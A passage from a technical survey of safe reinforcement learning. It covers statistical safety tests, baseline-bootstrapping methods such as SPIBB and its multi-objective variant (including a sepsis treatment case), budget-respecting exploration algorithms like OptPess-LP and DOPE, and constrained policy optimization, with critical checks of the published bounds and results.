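The trained policy had no collisions in either emergency. Hu and colleagues also compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%. Higher confidence led to fewer updates but steadier improvement, as one would expect if the test works. They describe the improvement as guaranteed and monotonic (never going down), but this overstates what the test can show, because 90% confidence allows an error rate of up to 10% per test even if the bootstrap is accurate.

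They scale returns from −1 to 1, rather than from 0 to 1 as Thomas and colleagues do, which adds another risk. If the candidate rarely takes the recorded actions, most of its importance weights are close to zero, and so is its estimated return. That is near the lowest possible score on a scale from 0 to 1, so the candidate fails, but on a scale from −1 to 1 the candidate may pass if the current policy scores below zero. PPO probably reduces this risk by keeping candidates close to the current policy, but rescaling the returns to start at 0 would be a simple improvement.

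Hu and colleagues also test a single return that combines speed, comfort, risk and collisions. Early in training, the comfort and risk scores got worse as the policy learned to drive more aggressively, and recovered only later. A test on the total return allows these scores to get worse as long as the total improves, whereas Berducci and Grosu's definition would require risk to pass a separate test.

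## Changing a policy only where the data suffice: multi-objective baseline bootstrapping

The safety tests in the last two sections accept or reject a candidate policy as a whole. If a candidate is better than the current policy in 49 states but unsafe in one, rejecting it loses all 49 improvements. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) instead decides for each state and action whether the data justify a change. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes designed it for learners that have a fixed dataset and can't collect more, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline policy, not the statistical resampling method.

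### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset.
2. Build a dynamics model from the observed frequencies.
3. Mark every pair that occurs fewer than N times.
4. Find the best policy in the model that gives every marked pair exactly the baseline's probability.

Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The data contain 120, 40 and 3 trials of these actions, and the minimum count is 20. The third action keeps its probability of 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

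| | First action | Second action | Third action | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in the data | 120 | 40 | 3 | |
| Estimated value of the action | 4 | 6 | 9 | |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Unrestricted learning in the model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.6 |

An unrestricted learner would always choose the third action based on three trials. SPIBB may miss a very good action, but in this state it chooses the third action no more often than the baseline did.

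A baseline with these probabilities would normally have tried the third action about 33 times in 163 visits, so the example fits data collected partly by another policy. If the baseline collected all the data, an action that is rare in a well-visited state is usually one the baseline seldom takes, and copying its small probability sacrifices little performance. In a rarely visited state every action is rare, so the new policy copies the baseline completely.

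Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If the third action's estimated value were 2 instead of 9, the variant would drop it and always choose the second. This variant has no guarantee, yet it did better than the original in most of their experiments. Baselines tend to take good actions more often, so the actions they rarely take are often bad. When a random policy collected the data, the original did slightly better.

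Both versions need the baseline's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to cases where the learner has to estimate them.

### The improvement bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy π′ satisfies V(π′) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, where π_b is the baseline and

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat V(\pi')-\hat V(\pi_b)\big].$$

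Here ζ is the loss the guarantee permits, V_max is an upper limit on the size of any return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The term in square brackets is the improvement predicted by the model. If it exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. The factor 2^S allows for an action leading to any of the S states.

Leaving out the predicted improvement and solving for the minimum count gives

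$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}.$$

Halving the permitted loss therefore quadruples the count. Greater confidence is much cheaper, because δ appears only inside the logarithm.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, applied this formula to Wet Chicken, a test problem with 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. Their baseline has an expected return of 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy. They permitted a loss of 8, which could leave the new policy barely better than random. With V_max = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula still requires 2.07 million records of a pair before the policy may change there. (They print 1.83 million, which doesn't match the values they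 give.)

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tightened the bound by replacing each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-way choices. The learner then needs accurate estimates only of single probabilities, and the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. This replacement happens only in the proof, so SPIBB runs as before. A second version uses the beta distribution to bound each probability more closely. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, still describe it as the best-known bound. Applied to Wet Chicken, the three bounds require these counts for each pair:

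| Permitted loss | Original bound | Two-way choices | Two-way choices with beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.07 million | 1.18 million | 0.87 million |
| 4 | 8.3 million | 4.7 million | 3.5 million |
| 1 | 132 million | 75 million | 56 million |

The savings are larger in bigger problems. With 750 states and 25 actions, two-way choices cut the count by a factor of about 22.

In practice, researchers choose much smaller thresholds by experiment. Scholl and colleagues got the best results in Wet Chicken with a minimum count of 7. At that setting, the original bound on the loss is about 4,300, which guarantees nothing because returns in this problem lie between 0 and 80.

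The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time. Unrestricted learning improved on the baseline on average, but fairly often produced catastrophic policies. This happened even with large datasets, because some state-action pairs still appeared only once or twice. With SPIBB, average performance in the worst 1% of runs matched or exceeded the baseline, except with the smallest datasets and low thresholds.

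SPIBB was also combined with a neural network for a simulated helicopter. The states are continuous, so the learner could not use exact counts and instead estimated them from nearby states. It improved on the baseline on average, and with thresholds of 8 or more it also did so in the worst 10% of runs. The same network without SPIBB did worse than the baseline. The theorem covers only finite problems with exact counts, so it does not guarantee improvement here.

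Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by using known structure. On a slippery grid, one unknown slip probability may govern many state-action pairs. If 20 pairs share it and each occurs 5 times, the learner can estimate it from 100 samples. They also remove actions that can't be optimal under any transition probabilities, by comparing the best and worst outcomes of each action. They report data savings of several orders of magnitude, but the user has to know beforehand which transitions share a probability.

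### A softer limit and a faulty proof

A fixed threshold treats 19 trials very differently from 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a limit on the total change in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The error term e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the pair's count. In the three-action example, moving some probability from the first action to the third uses 2.7 times as much of the allowance as moving it to the second. The policy can therefore shift slightly towards a rare action. This version, Soft-SPIBB, produced better policies than SPIBB in experiments, and its designers also claimed a safety guarantee.

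Scholl and colleagues first showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that this guarantee does not hold as stated. The proof assumes that uncertainty grows only slightly from one step to the next, with the expected error term of the next state-action pair less than 1/γ times that of the current pair. In their counterexample, one action leads to two end states with equal probability. If the data contain 200 trials of the action, each end state has about 100 visits, so its error term is 1.41 times that of the action. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. They also tested randomly generated problems and, for discount factors above 0.6, never found a baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

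A second theorem in the Soft-SPIBB paper avoids this assumption but requires the new policy to choose actions that are at least as good, on average, as the baseline's in every state. The algorithms did not enforce this. Scholl and colleagues added it as a constraint:

$$\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi'(a\mid s)\ge\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

Scholl and colleagues also changed how the learner estimates the action values Q̂. In the original theorem, these estimates came from the model, but the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities. They therefore average the returns that followed each state-action pair in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max bounds the size of any return. The corrected theorem still assumes that the recorded returns for a pair are independent, which is doubtful when one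 trajectory visits the pair repeatedly and the returns overlap.

In Wet Chicken, ε = 0.01 limits the loss to 8. The baseline scored 29.5, so the guaranteed minimum was 21.5. After a million steps, the worst 1% of 10,000 runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. No run fell below the minimum, which suggests the bound is very loose. The best performer in the SPIBB family was another soft variant, which limits only increases in probability and has no proven guarantee.

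### Doing no worse on any objective

All these methods protect a single return. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend them to several objectives, treating costs as negative rewards. The learner solves

$$\max_\pi \sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(V_k(\pi)>V_k(\pi_b)-\zeta\ \text{ for every } k\big)>1-\delta.$$

The weights λ_k are the user's preferences. The learner uses them to choose among the permitted policies, but they can't make other policies permissible. A user who mistakenly gives safety a weight of zero should still get a policy about as safe as the baseline. The limits come from the baseline's performance, so the user doesn't have to choose a cost budget.

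In the three-action example, suppose the actions have safety costs of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The baseline's expected cost is 0.12, while the SPIBB policy's is 0.17, so the SPIBB policy is no longer permissible. If the third action has to keep its probability of 0.2, the learner can't move probability from the first action to the second without raising the cost, so it keeps the baseline. A soft limit lets the learner shift slightly towards the third action, which seems better on both objectives.

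Satija and colleagues use the soft limit because it worked better in earlier experiments. In each state, their algorithm, S-OPT, solves a small linear program. It maximises the weighted value under the soft limit while keeping the estimated average value of the chosen actions at least as high as the baseline's for every objective. These per-state constraints are stricter than those of the overall problem, because they rule out raising the cost slightly in one state to reduce it greatly in another. Adding objectives barely affects the error terms, which grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives.

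Their theorem limits the loss on each objective to εV_max/(1 − γ). S-OPT includes the constraint that Soft-SPIBB lacked, so it does not need the false assumption about uncertainty. However, it takes the baseline's action values from the model, a step that Scholl and colleagues replaced. They don't discuss the multi-objective version, but their objection seems to apply to it too.

A second algorithm, H-OPT, applies the importance-sampling test of Thomas and colleagues to each of the d objectives, with failure probability δ/d. Each lower bound must be at least the baseline's observed return on that objective, which H-OPT, like the cart-pole rule, treats as exact. Satija and colleagues also write the search and the test as one optimisation problem, which brings back the multiple-comparisons problem unless the search finishes before any test data are used. *SNPL* (2025) addresses this problem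 by using the data to narrow a set of candidates and correcting the joint lower bounds for that selection. It returns the baseline if no candidate passes on every objective.

Satija and colleagues tested S-OPT and H-OPT on 100 random 10 × 10 grids, with a goal worth 1,000 points and pits that the agent should avoid. The datasets contained 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and δ was 0.1. A learner that only maximised the weighted sum often did worse than the baseline on at least one objective, however much data it had. Adding the baseline constraints without the soft limit helped only with larger datasets. S-OPT and H-OPT kept their failure rates below 10%, and S-OPT improved more than H-OPT after tuning. The theorem can't explain this success, because with γ = 0.99 even the smallest ε they tried, 0.01, permits a loss of about 1,000 points, the entire reward for reaching the goal.

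### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right doses are uncertain. Satija and colleagues used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients in the public MIMIC-III database. They grouped 48 clinical variables into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions. A policy earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. A second objective deducted 10 points for every treatment that occurred fewer than 10 times in the patient's current state in the training data.

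They divided the patients at random ten times and estimated each policy's returns on the test patients. The table gives the doubly robust estimates, which combine importance sampling with a model.

| User's preference | Method | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum with baseline constraints | 91.6 | 15.2 |
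| Survival only | S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Survival only | H-OPT | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | Weighted sum with baseline constraints | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Both equally | S-OPT | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Both equally | H-OPT | 86.4 | 2.6 |

Satija and colleagues emphasise that S-OPT and H-OPT stayed within both limits. But when the user cared only about survival, H-OPT probably returned the clinicians' policy unchanged. Its score of 65.95 matches a figure the paper gives elsewhere for the clinicians on a test set.

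S-OPT's results are also puzzling. It scored 66.1 when set to maximise survival alone and 86.8 when set to avoid rare treatments as well, although under the same constraints the better policy would have been available in both cases. The scores probably differ because Satija and colleagues tuned ε separately for each preference. With equal preferences, S-OPT's results are identical to those of the method without the soft limit, so the limit apparently had no effect there.

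The policies did differ in their use of vasopressors, which doctors can check. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians' most common choice was to give none. A policy trained only on survival recommended them in 562 of those states, including 295 with large doses. S-OPT with equal preferences recommended them in 93, including 47 with large doses. So the second objective discouraged unusual treatment, though unusual treatment isn't necessarily harmful.

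The survival estimates can't support a clinical claim. If we ignore discounting, a return of 64.8 corresponds to 82% survival, and a return of 97.7 corresponds to 99%. Saving nearly every sepsis patient would be extraordinary, so the 99% estimate more likely reflects a problem with the evaluation than a medical advance. Doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons that the 48 variables don't record, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the resulting bias. Grouping patients into 750 states may also hide differences that affect their response to treatment.

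A second estimator on the same data can't resolve these doubts, because it shares most of the weaknesses. The two estimators also disagree about one of the safety limits. For the weighted sum with baseline constraints and a preference for survival only, the doubly robust estimate of the rare-treatment penalty is 15.2, above the clinicians' 13.6, but the weighted doubly robust estimate is just below theirs. Satija and colleagues warn against reading their results as a claim that the policies are ready for intensive care. Estimates like these can help researchers discard bad policies and choose which ones doctors should examine, but showing that a policy saves lives would take a prospective trial.

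The count-based guarantee doesn't help here either. Limiting the loss to 10 points, or about 5 percentage points of survival, would require roughly 790 million records of each state-treatment pair, even when each choice is between only two options.

### When the baseline is not safe enough

SPIBB compares a new policy with the baseline, so it can't make an unsafe baseline acceptable. Satija and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to a fixed budget by having the learner return a policy only if its predicted improvement, after allowing for error, is large enough to meet the budget.

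*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield that removes dangerous actions before SPIBB optimises the policy. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The algorithm computes an interval for each transition probability from the data. For each action, it finds the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in those intervals and the safest choices afterwards. It removes actions for which this probability is too low. On four test problems, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

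The intervals are wide when data are scarce. If each interval is allowed a 0.001 probability of missing the true value, its margin is ±0.44 after 20 trials and ±0.044 after 2,000. The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so limiting the risk of each decision doesn't by itself limit the risk of an episode. With a required success probability of 95%, the shield could repeatedly allow an action that has a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Taking that action ten times would bring the total risk to 40%.

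## Learning without exceeding the budget: a known safe policy and a table of states

SPIBB improves a policy from a fixed dataset. An agent that collects its own data has a harder problem, because it has to try unfamiliar actions to learn about them, and any of those might take it over the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm that keeps every policy it runs within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. It is designed for problems small enough to store in a table with one entry per state and action. It also needs a starting policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the budget.

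OptPess-LP compares each policy with the budget instead of with the previous policy. Unlike Berducci and Grosu's no-worse rule, it can therefore accept a policy with a higher cost than the previous one, as long as that cost is within the budget.

### One episode of OptPess-LP

Each episode has H steps, and each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The budget is d, the safe policy's expected cost is c₀, and the difference d − c₀ is the slack. Before each of the K episodes, the algorithm does the following:

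1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs by averaging over earlier episodes.
2. It gives each estimate a margin β = √(Z/n), where n is the number of visits to that state-action pair at that step of the episode, and Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
3. It raises the estimated rewards to r̂ + αβ and the estimated costs to ĉ + (1 + HS)β.
4. It computes the safe policy's cost from the raised estimates. If the result is at least halfway from c₀ to d, it runs the safe policy.
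5. Otherwise, it solves the linear program for the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d, and runs that policy.

The factor 1 + HS covers error in the cost itself (the 1) and error in the next-state probabilities (the HS). Each of the S probabilities may be off by β, and the next state can change the remaining cost by up to H, which gives HSβ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the margins in all K episodes are wide enough that the raised cost never understates a policy's true cost. Any policy that passes step 5 is then within the budget. Here δ covers the whole run, whereas in Daedalus it applied to each test separately, so the risk grew with every test. A longer run only increases the logarithm in Z.

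Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a policy has an estimated cost of 0.08 with a total margin of 0.05. Its pessimistic cost is 0.13, so the linear program excludes it. The margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. If the estimate stays at 0.08, the policy becomes available at 6.25 times the original data, when the margin is 0.02. A policy with the same initial margin but an estimated cost of 0.099 would need 2,500 times the data, so the agent approaches the limit of its budget very slowly.

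As with any budget on expected cost, this guarantee doesn't limit the cost of a single episode.

### Why pessimism needs optimism

Pessimism alone could stop the agent from learning. A rarely tried action has a wide margin and therefore a high pessimistic cost, so the agent avoids it and the margin stays wide. The bonus αβ on the reward counteracts this by making rarely tried actions more attractive.

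The two-action example shows how large the bonus has to be. Suppose the agent knows everything except the cost of the fast action, which it correctly estimates at 0.3, with a margin of 0.2. It has to treat the cost as 0.5, so it can choose the fast action only 11% of the time instead of 20%. This lowers its expected reward from 5.2 to 4.67. For this policy to look as good as the true optimum, the fast action needs a bonus of 4.8, which is 24 times the margin.

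The factor 24 is the Lagrange multiplier from the first section, the rate at which reward trades against cost. It equals the optimal policy's advantage over the safe one, 1.2, divided by the slack, 0.05. An agent that is still learning doesn't know this advantage, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a multiple of H, the largest advantage possible:

$$\alpha = 1+SH+\frac{4H(1+SH)}{d-c_0}.$$

With this bonus, the chosen policy's predicted reward is always at least as high as the true optimum's reward, even if the pessimistic constraint excludes the optimum. If the policy then earns less than predicted, the shortfall comes from the bonuses and estimation errors. Both shrink as the agent revisits the state-action pairs involved, so it can't remain over-optimistic about the same actions forever.

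The slack also lets the agent experiment. If the agent has never tried the fast action and assumes it has the worst possible cost of 1, it can still take that action in 5.3% of episodes. If the safe policy had a cost of 0.1, the agent couldn't try the fast action at all.

### Regret and slack

Regret is the total reward the agent gives up by not using the optimal policy from the start:

$$\text{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_R(\pi^*)-V_R(\pi_k)\big).$$

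Always playing slow has a regret of 1.2 per episode, or 12,000 over 10,000 episodes. For OptPess-LP, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is no violation in any episode and

$$\text{Reg}(K)=\tilde O\left(\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{d-c_0,\,(d-c_0)^2\}}\right),$$

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes double the total regret and halve the average. The second term includes the reward lost while the agent is still running the safe policy. Halving the slack doubles the first term and, if the slack is below 1, quadruples the second. A very cautious safe policy therefore helps in one respect, because its large slack lets the agent start exploring sooner, though each episode before then earns little.

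### Bounded violation without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, adjusts a multiplier after each episode, like the primal-dual methods described earlier. In episode k it aims for a cost of d − ε_k, where ε_k shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. This margin compensates for earlier overshoots and keeps the total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. The algorithm has the same leading term in its regret bound as OptPess-LP but needs only dynamic programming instead of a linear program.

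This is a much weaker safety guarantee. The total adds violations with their signs, so it permits the error cancellation that Müller and colleagues criticise, and the agent may exceed the budget in early episodes. The constant can also be very large. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, a slack of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the published formula keeps ε_k above half the slack for about 330 billion episodes, and the bound on total violation allows for the largest possible overshoot in each. Actual violations may be far smaller, because a large ε_k quickly raises the multiplier and makes the agent cautious, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

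### DOPE and tighter bounds

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) adds a second form of optimism. Its linear program chooses both a policy and a transition rule consistent with the data, so the agent can plan as if an untested action had favourable consequences. A favourable rule might understate the cost, but the penalty on costs is large enough to cover the difference. The algorithm runs the safe policy for a preset number of episodes, then uses the linear program.

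DOPE also bases its margins for transitions on how much the outcomes vary. If an action has always led to the same state, its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. DOPE's regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a minor flaw in this analysis. The proof requires that the penalty never grow as data accumulate, but DOPE's penalty sometimes can. A slightly larger penalty repairs the proof. Their algorithm, DOPE+, lowers the bound by a further factor of √H by using the fact that an episode's total reward or cost can't exceed H, so the uncertainty can't be at its maximum in every step.

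The table compares the leading terms for the example with ten states, two actions, ten steps and a slack of 0.5. The last column shows how many episodes it takes for the term to fall below HK, the regret of an agent that earns nothing while the optimal policy earns the maximum.

| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret bound | Episodes before it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | 80 million |
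| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/(d − c₀) | 8 million |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK)/(d − c₀) | 800,000 |

No algorithm can do better than the order of H^1.5 √(SAK), even without constraints. DOPE+ comes within a factor of √S of this limit if the slack is comparable to H. In the example, where the slack is small, its leading term is 63 times as large.

The omitted constants can matter more than these improvements. In a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.05 in the formulas, the DOPE+ penalty would still be about 49,000 per step at the end, although the cost of a step is at most 1. The repaired DOPE penalty would be about 0.6 per step, or 6 per episode, which is twelve times the slack. With either penalty, the safe policy itself would fail the pessimistic test throughout the run. The theorems describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but using these algorithms will probably require shrinking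 the margins, after which the proof no longer applies.

### Three simulated problems

Liu and colleagues ran no experiments, so Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP themselves and compared it with DOPE on three problems, with 20 runs each:

| Problem | Choice at each step | Steps | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of three states | Stay, or move to the next state | 6 | Stay at most 3 times on average |
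| Media streaming with a buffer of 20 packets | Fast service (90% chance of a packet) or slow service (10%) | 10 | Use fast service at most 5 times on average |
| Shop with room for 6 items | How many items to order | 7 | Limit on ordering and storage costs |

The safe policy was the optimal policy for a tighter budget, which the paper gives as 20% of the real budget in some passages and 10% in others.

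Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the budget. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that uses optimism but no pessimism, exceeded it substantially, though its regret in the shop problem was lower than DOPE's. OptPess-LP ran its safe policy for so long that its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had begun to level off. Less cautious safe policies reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

Bura and colleagues show regret only in graphs, but the ring is simple enough to work out roughly what happens. Staying in state 3 earns 3, so the best policy stays there three times and earns 9. A safe policy with 20% of the budget earns 1.8, so each episode spent on it adds 7.2 to the regret. (The paper describes the 3 as something to minimise, but then always moving would be optimal and the constraint would be irrelevant.)

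Suppose the safe policy always followed the same path, in a run of a million episodes with a total failure probability of 5%. OptPess-LP's rule would make it run the safe policy for about 220,000 episodes, accumulating a regret of 1.6 million, before trying anything else. DOPE's margins would be small enough to try something else after about 6,000 episodes. Both episode counts are higher for a randomised safe policy, which visits each state-action pair less often. The ring also favours DOPE, because its actions have deterministic outcomes and variance-based margins shrink fastest in that case.

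### Adding constraints

These algorithms handle one constraint, but adding more may not require much more data. The sample bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, because the agent estimates the transition probabilities once and can use them to evaluate any number of costs. In the ten-state problem, the bound is only 49% higher for 1,000 constraints than for one.

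The number of states has a much larger effect, since doubling it roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. In an unconstrained problem, the analysis can track the optimal policy using the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states after it. CMDPs have no such equation for the optimal policy, so the proof for CMDPs requires accurate estimates for all policies at once.

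Their result allows the final policy to exceed each budget by ε, so it doesn't directly apply to learning without violations. The agent would need a policy whose costs are strictly below every budget, and its regret would presumably depend on the smallest slack. Extra constraints could then increase regret substantially, even though their costs are easy to estimate.

### The need for a safe policy

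Staying within the budget from the first episode requires some prior knowledge, and it is realistic to assume a known safe policy when a cautious controller is already in use. But if that controller exceeds the budget, the agent will violate the constraint in every episode in which it uses the controller, and the theorem's safety guarantee will not apply.

Liu and colleagues show that an agent that doesn't know the safe policy's exact cost can run the policy until it has a good enough estimate, then use an upper bound on the cost in place of c₀. In the ten-state example, with K = 1 million and a 5% failure probability for this stage, their formula requires at most 113 episodes. This seems far too low, because the formula treats the steps of an episode as independent measurements, but one early event can affect all the later costs. Hoeffding's inequality for a total between 0 and H requires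 H³/2 times as many episodes, or about 56,000 here.

### Beyond small tables

A table quickly becomes impractical. Six sensors with ten possible readings each give a million states, and the factor S^1.5 in the OptPess-LP bound becomes a billion. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in linear CMDPs, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and action. Its algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode, and its regret grows with √K. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states and is polynomial in the problem's other parameters. Earlier algorithms for linear CMDPs either violated the constraint or could need exponential time. The result covers only one constraint on an expected value, and the designer has to find features that make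 the problem linear.

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026), Murali, Deka and Baumann address computing time in a different setting. They consider an agent, such as a planetary rover, that knows where each action leads but not how safe or rewarding each place is. The agent must be in a safe state at every step, which is stricter than keeping an average within a budget. They assume a set of safe starting states and a known limit on how fast safety can change with distance, rather than a safe policy.

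Suppose a grid cell has a safety score of at least 0.5, the minimum safe score is 0.3, and the score can change by at most 0.08 per unit of distance. Every cell within 2.5 units of it is then safe. The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, lets the agent enter one of these cells only if the agent can get there and back through cells that the algorithm has also certified as safe. The agent first explores the edge of the certified area, where the estimates are least certain, and later maximises reward inside the area.

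Earlier methods for this problem use Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of unknown functions. Updating one takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP averages nearby measurements and keeps running totals for each cell, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements. The averaging introduces an error that more data can't remove. With the published settings, the theorem guarantees at best a discounted return within 16 of the best safe one, where the maximum possible return is 100 if rewards are between 0 and 1.

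Murali and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian-process method on terrain data from Mars. The map was a 40 × 40 grid, and about a sixth of the cells had slopes steeper than 29 degrees, which counted as unsafe.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | Gaussian-process method |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, maximising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
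| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The first row can't be a count of cells, because the grid has only 1,600, of which about 1,330 are safe. It may count state-action pairs, but the paper doesn't state this. The Gaussian-process method also uses a rule that stops exploration early, which may partly explain its smaller safe area. One violation on one map, with no stated number of repetitions, is weak evidence of which method is safer.

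The saving in computing time is more convincing. Exploration was almost 14 times faster, though the whole run was only 2.4 times faster. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements, which could outweigh the saving for a rover if each one requires a drive. The method also stores totals for every cell, so it still needs a table, although updating it takes less computation.

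## Saving real-world data by training on predicted experience

The algorithms in the last section store their estimates in a table, which isn't possible for a walking robot. Its joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Neural networks can handle such states, but they usually need a lot of practice, and an untrained robot can do damage while it practises. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, let a learned model supply much of the practice. Their algorithm, CMBPO, repeats four steps:

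1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the data.
2. Fit an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state.
3. Start short rollouts in the ensemble from stored real states.
4. Update the policy with a model-free method, on a mixture of real and predicted data.

They report that CMBPO matched model-free methods on simulated robots with 10 to 20 times less data from the environment. Berducci and Grosu's model-based routine has a similar loop, but it tests each candidate policy on real episodes before using it. CMBPO uses each new policy immediately, so its safety depends on how step 4 changes the policy.

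### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the method that CMBPO uses for step 4, known as CPO. It predicts how a small change in the policy will affect the expected cost. The prediction relies on the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy π, compared with following π throughout. For a new policy π′, the following holds exactly:

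$$V_C(\pi')-V_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over the states that the new policy visits, and nobody has data on those before it runs. CPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead. If the two policies choose similar actions, they also visit similar states, so the error from this substitution is small.

CPO measures similarity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Each update must keep the average divergence below a limit κ, and the policies that satisfy this form the trust region. Within it, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that the result satisfies

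$$V_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action.

Even an exact update can therefore exceed the budget. Zanger and colleagues use κ = 0.01 and discount costs with γ = 0.97, which makes the possible overshoot 152 times ε_C. If ε_C is 0.1, the overshoot can reach 15, above their budget of 10. With κ = 0.01, on average at most 7% of the probability moves from some actions to others. The bound is still large because small changes at every step add up over an episode, and it allows for the worst case.

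Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the budget. If the first policy is feasible, this update would keep all later ones feasible too. They don't use it because its steps would be very small when γ is close to 1.

The practical algorithm also approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic function. This leaves a small optimization problem with one multiplier for each constraint and one for the trust region. CPO computes these multipliers from scratch at every update, whereas the primal-dual methods in the first section adjust them gradually. CPO then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the budget. If no policy in the trust region appears feasible, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

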